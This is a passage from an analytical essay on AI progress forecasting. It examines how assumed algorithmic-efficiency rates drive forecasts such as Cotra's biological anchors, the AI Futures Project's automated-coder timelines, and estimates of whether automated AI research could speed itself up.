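| 2 | 9 hours | 58 hours | 90% | 98% |
| 3 | 27 hours | 439 hours | 96.4% | 99.8% |

The gap in success rates grows to 13 percentage points in the first year and then falls to about 3, while the frontier developer's horizon goes from 2.5 to 16 times as long. Fogelson and colleagues found the same pattern when they projected METR's trend for tasks of 4 minutes, 1 hour and 4 hours.

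The appropriate scale depends on what the user values. By the third year, a programmer who checks an agent's work every hour will hardly notice the difference between the two models, while one who wants to leave the agent alone for as long as possible will notice a large difference. Someone for whom each failure is expensive would also prefer the frontier model, because the other still fails about 16 times as often on the one-hour tasks.

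The same distinction applies to export controls on chips. They can hold a rival back permanently on a measure with no upper limit. If the concern is a fixed threshold, such as reliably guiding a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure, the controls only delay the rival in reaching it.

Fogelson and colleagues describe long-run results but don't say how long convergence takes. They also assume that small developers continue to benefit from shared progress in algorithms and hardware, which would slow if leading companies kept more of their methods secret. In a winner-take-all competition, such as bidding for a government contract that goes to the best model, the frontier developer keeps winning however small its lead becomes.

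## How AGI forecasts use efficiency rates

Forecasters who measure the distance to AGI in effective compute have to assume an efficiency rate, which may come from a task that has little to do with AGI. Nobody can check whether the rate holds for AGI, because no model has reached it.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra published the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020. She wanted to predict when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To guess how much compute it would take to train, she used several comparisons with biology, such as the computation that a human brain performs. She then projected the price of compute, how much companies would spend on it, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. Her median date was around 2050.

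Cotra based her efficiency rate mainly on Hernandez and Brown's ImageNet study, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. Her other source, a 2013 study of six mostly older fields, suggested halving times between 13 and 36 months. Cotra thought 16 months was probably too fast for a transformative model, and Scott Alexander quotes her reasoning at length in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Large groups of researchers had worked directly on ImageNet accuracy, but nobody could work directly on reducing the compute needed for a model that nobody had trained, so progress would have to carry over from proxies such as image classifiers. A transformative model might also need separate advances in vision, language and motor control.

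She settled on about 30 months. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model and expected many readers to change her assumption.

Cotra had therefore seen that matching a 2012 image classifier was the wrong measure of performance, and she corrected for it. Judging by later estimates, she corrected in the wrong direction. A thousandfold gain in efficiency takes about ten halvings, which gives these waiting times:

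| Halving time | Where it comes from | Years to gain a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 months | Cotra's adjusted figure | 24.9 |
| 16 months | Hernandez and Brown, images | 13.3 |
| 8 months | Ho and colleagues, prediction loss | 6.6 |

The first and last rows differ by about 18 years, of which nearly 12 come from Cotra's adjustment and less than 7 from using images instead of text.

The full forecast was less sensitive than this, because cheaper chips and bigger budgets also add effective compute. In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs used by Cotra, and by Tom Davidson in a 2023 extension of her model, with Epoch AI's measurements. Alexander reports that the two forecasters expected algorithms to improve by 1.3× a year and effective compute to grow by 3.6×. Epoch AI's figures were 3.0× and 10.7×. A thousandfold increase in effective compute takes 5.4 years at the expected rate and 2.9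 years at the measured rate. Changing only the algorithmic rate to Epoch AI's figure gives 3.3 years, so the algorithmic rate accounts for most of the difference.

Alexander considers Cotra's date about twenty years too late, while Ho, in his essay for Epoch AI, says only that it may have been over a decade too late. Davidson's model, which also lets AI speed up research, had a median of 2043, which moved to 2030 when Crox reran it with Epoch AI's numbers. Part of that 13-year shift comes from correcting smaller errors, such as ignoring that training runs would get longer. All of these figures compare one forecast with another. Alexander finds 2030 plausible because it agrees with current opinion, but that agreement doesn't show the date is right.

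He attributes the error to AlexNet's accuracy being an easy target, for which researchers had already found the simple improvements, whereas pushing the frontier is hard and leaves more room for progress. This fits Erdil and Besiroglu's finding that halving times shorten near the best accuracy of the day. But the replacement rate of 3.0× comes from text prediction, which doesn't measure the frontier of general ability either. If the NanoGPT speedrun's 1.6× a year is closer to the true rate, Hernandez and Brown's 1.7× was about right and the mistake was mostly in the adjustment.

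Some critics noticed this weakness at the time. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that a complicated model could depend on one or two parameters, and pointed out that the algorithmic forecast rested on a single paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that Cotra had given algorithmic efficiency a fixed value instead of a range. As a result, her model assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters' current median.

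Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the method, partly because he expected a paradigm change that no halving time could represent. Alexander replies that progress has been smooth so far, and he doesn't count reasoning models as a large enough break. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting bounds. His defence works better for the latest plausible date than for the earliest, because underestimating efficiency can only make the forecast too late.

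### From time horizons to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses a benchmark instead of the human brain as the reference point for its forecast. Its main milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) relates METR's time horizon to effective compute and sets the horizon at which an AI would count as an automated coder. This gives the effective compute needed to reach that milestone. The model then simulates how effective compute grows to that level as the company adds chips and researchers, runs more experiments and gets more help from AI. The simulations use ranges for the inputs, which addresses Hobbhahn's objection.

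An error in the efficiency rate does less damage here than in Cotra's forecast. Effective compute has no meaning without some measure of equal capability, as the forecasters themselves note, so they tie it to an observed trend. In the August 2026 version, the ECI rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and the line passes through the current score of 161 and the current pace of 15 points a year. Suppose the automated coder is 30 points away and training compute grows 4× a year:

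| Assumed efficiency gain | Growth in effective compute | Wait if training compute keeps growing | Wait if training compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 12× a year | 2 years | 4.5 years |
| 10× a year | 40× a year | 2 years | 3.2 years |

A higher efficiency rate makes effective compute grow faster, but it also raises the amount of effective compute per ECI point, so the two effects cancel as long as past trends continue. They did not cancel in Cotra's forecast, because its target was a fixed number of operations. The efficiency rate does affect ECI-based forecasts if the inputs change, as in the last column, which assumes that algorithms keep improving at the old pace. In the AI Futures model, algorithmic progress would slow because researchers would have less compute for experiments.

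The forecasts are more sensitive to the time horizon. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier. Both had shortened their estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder needs, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

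A simple extrapolation shows which change matters more. Assume a current 80% horizon of one hour and a working year of 2,000 hours:

| Doubling time | Required horizon | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 5.8 years |
| 4 months | 3 years | 4.2 years |
| 4 months | 1 year | 3.7 years |

The faster doubling time brings the date forward by 19 months and the lower requirement by 6. The full model gives earlier dates, partly because the forecasters expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially. They argue that this must happen eventually, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. In December 2025, replacing this assumption with a plain exponential made Kokotajlo's date five years later, at 2034, although using the recent four-month doubling time brought it forward again to 2030.

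Changes in how the model treats automated research have mattered more than new data. The December version put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model. At Lifland's median settings the shift was five years, and about two of those came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding. In the older model, doubling the speed of research implicitly doubled the rate of efficiency improvement forever, with no allowance for ideas getting harder to find. Slower projected growth in chips and staff, the need for compute to run experiments, and revised parameters each accounted for another year.

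The argument depends on the point at which AI can do all the coding inside an AI company. Nobody knows what horizon on METR's tidier tasks corresponds to that point, or whether any finite horizon does. Kokotajlo's change from three years to one suggests that this uncertainty matters a great deal.

In August the AI Futures Project therefore added two other ways to estimate when the milestone will be reached. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the forecasters prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. A simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses are an uplift of 2× today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20× for an automated coder. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date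 of spring 2028. If today's uplift is only 1.2×, the upper end of the range he cites from a METR study, the same calculation gives 33 months, or spring 2029.

Uplift is a much more relevant measure for the forecast, but the data are poor. The main evidence for rapid growth is that Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 1.25× in one survey and 4× in another about seven months later. Kokotajlo argues that the doubling time wouldn't change much if employees exaggerated to the same degree in both surveys. However, it would change substantially if they exaggerated more as they grew more enthusiastic about the tools.

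Kokotajlo was also struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the same people chose the parameters, and all three methods use the same forecast of effective compute. According to a note in the update, the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before choosing his own uplift parameters.

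The August forecasts predicted slightly earlier dates than the spring ones. Brendan Halstead, who published his forecasts alongside Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, gives the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, lower than his model's 70% and nearly 90%. All of these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, with no government or voluntary slowdown.

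### Whether research would speed itself up

Once AI can do AI research by itself, better algorithms would give a company more capable or more numerous AI researchers, who could find still better algorithms. Whether this would speed up or fizzle out depends on the returns to software research, r. If doubling all the research effort to date multiplies compute efficiency by 2^r, the return is r. With S for cumulative effort and A for efficiency,

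A = S^r

Suppose AI does all the research and its effort each year is proportional to A. Then S grows each year by an amount proportional to S^r, so its growth rate is proportional to S^r ÷ S, or S^(r−1). As work accumulates, the growth rate rises if r is above 1, even with a fixed stock of chips, and falls if r is below 1. Researchers call the first case a software intelligence explosion.

To estimate r from the past, one divides two growth rates:

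r = growth in ln(efficiency) ÷ growth in ln(research effort)

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, assumes that research effort, which combines researchers with the compute they use, has tripled each year. For efficiency, the paper uses the threefold annual rate from text prediction, which gives an r of exactly 1, but it also lists faster and slower estimates.

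Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), guesses that the rate for useful tasks such as autonomous programming is 4.5× a year or possibly much more. He compared recent improvements with what extra compute seems to buy. The choice of rate changes the answer completely:

| Efficiency gain per year | Performance measure | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Training a small model to a fixed loss (speedrun) | 0.43 |
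| 3× | Prediction loss (Ho and colleagues) | 1.00 |
| 3.5× | Time horizon (Whitfill and colleagues) | 1.14 |
| 4.5× | Useful tasks (Greenblatt's guess) | 1.37 |
| 10× | General capability, with post-training (Ho's guess) | 2.10 |

Ho thinks replacing 3× with his 10× should raise published estimates of r several-fold, though in this formula it only doubles r. He also cautions that progress may have been slower before the recent growth in post-training. If so, a forecaster should compare the higher rate with recent growth in research effort, which may have been much faster than threefold. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

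Even a well-measured r wouldn't be enough, because efficiency isn't the same as skill at research. Cunningham and colleagues add the missing links. Progress speeds itself up if

r × (extra research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of ln(efficiency)) > 1

They put the last term at 6.5, meaning that a 2.72-fold gain in efficiency adds 6.5 ECI points. If r is 1, each point would have to raise research effort by 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They roughly estimate the actual effect by spreading the 4× speedup reported by Anthropic's engineers over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives ln(4) ÷ 16, or about 9% per point. This is below 15%, and they consider 4× an overestimate, so they conclude that progress probably doesn't sustain its own acceleration yet. But they think the effect per point is growing, and they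 don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

With Ho's 10× in place of 3×, the threshold falls to 7% and the conclusion reverses, as it would for any rate above about 7× a year. But a tenfold gain at 6.5 points per unit implies that better algorithms alone add 15 ECI points a year. That equals the whole recent trend, so larger training runs would have contributed nothing.

The sixfold rate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* comes with a lower slope, about 4 ECI points per unit. This implies 7.1 points a year from algorithms, the same as a threefold rate with a slope of 6.5, and the threshold returns to about 15%. As with time horizons, the rate and the slope have to come from the same study. However, Ho notes that capabilities recently improved without much growth in training compute, which would mean that algorithms account for more of the trend.

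The ECI may also be the wrong measure for the second link. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the rest of the economy. Only the narrow abilities have to improve for AI research to speed itself up. A software intelligence explosion could therefore make AI extremely good at optimising training code while it improves slowly at work that is hard to check, so it would not necessarily produce AGI.

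### When better algorithms need more compute

All these calculations assume that better algorithms would have helped as much without larger training runs. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues compare two simple models of capability C, where A stands for the quality of algorithms and T for training compute:

C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

In the second model, which they offer as an extreme case, algorithms help only as far as there is enough compute to use them. Suppose A and T both grow 4× a year for two years, after which T stops growing and A continues:

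| Year | A | T | C in the first model | C in the second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 256 | 256 |
| 3 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 | 256 |
| 4 | 256 | 16 | 4,096 | 256 |

The models agree exactly for the first two years. An analyst who divided C by T would find a fourfold yearly gain from algorithms in both, and might use it to predict rapid progress after AI takes over research while the stock of chips stays fixed. That prediction fails immediately in the second model. The analyst couldn't tell the models apart from the historical rate, because compute grew throughout that period.

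The real effect is much less extreme. Forethought's doubling times for efficiency are about 7 months with growing compute and 13 months at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP. If research effort triples each year, these correspond to r values of about 1.1 and 0.6, which are on opposite sides of the threshold.

That comparison probably understates the prospects for an explosion. A company that automated research today would have a fixed supply of compute, but it could train models with far more than 10¹⁸ FLOP. By the same curves, a company that had 2 × 10²³ FLOP all along would have gained the full 21,400× from the same inventions. However, most of the gain came from switching to the Transformer, and an automated researcher can't make that switch again. The evidence also concerns prediction loss, whereas the argument depends on gains in research ability.

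Forethought argues that scale dependence could even make an explosion more likely. If larger training runs make new groups of algorithms useful, a company that automates research with much more compute than anyone has now might find many of them. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that researchers will turn to algorithms for smaller runs once budgets stop growing. In either case, past returns would be a poor guide to future returns, which could be higher or lower.

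Ho now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before studying the question, because he expects compute to be a strong bottleneck. He still gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year. He thinks better training environments might get around the bottleneck, since gains from data may depend less on scale. Greenblatt's distinction matters here because automated research could supply more of these environments if AI systems can generate them. If people have to build them by hand, they are more like something a company has to buy, and better algorithms won't increase the supply.

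Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues rely less on historical efficiency rates for this stage. They estimate how quickly AI improves at research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. In the median case of the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, if taste were the only thing improving after full automation, each doubling of AI's speedup of research would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings get faster. Taste is more relevant to the argument than loss is, but the forecasters had to infer its rate of improvement from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures. In August 2026 they also began to account for the time needed to train a new model with each improvement, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

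Policy proposals also use efficiency rates. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP, and cites the threefold annual rate as a reason to restrict research on algorithms too. At that rate, a run at the limit in five years would match a run that takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. Forethought argues that if most gains depend on larger runs, the limit would stay effective for longer and the case for restricting research would be weaker. Letting training runs grow while trying to slow algorithmic progress would be harder to carry out, because at larger scales even a poor implementation of a scale-dependent method clearly beats the old method.
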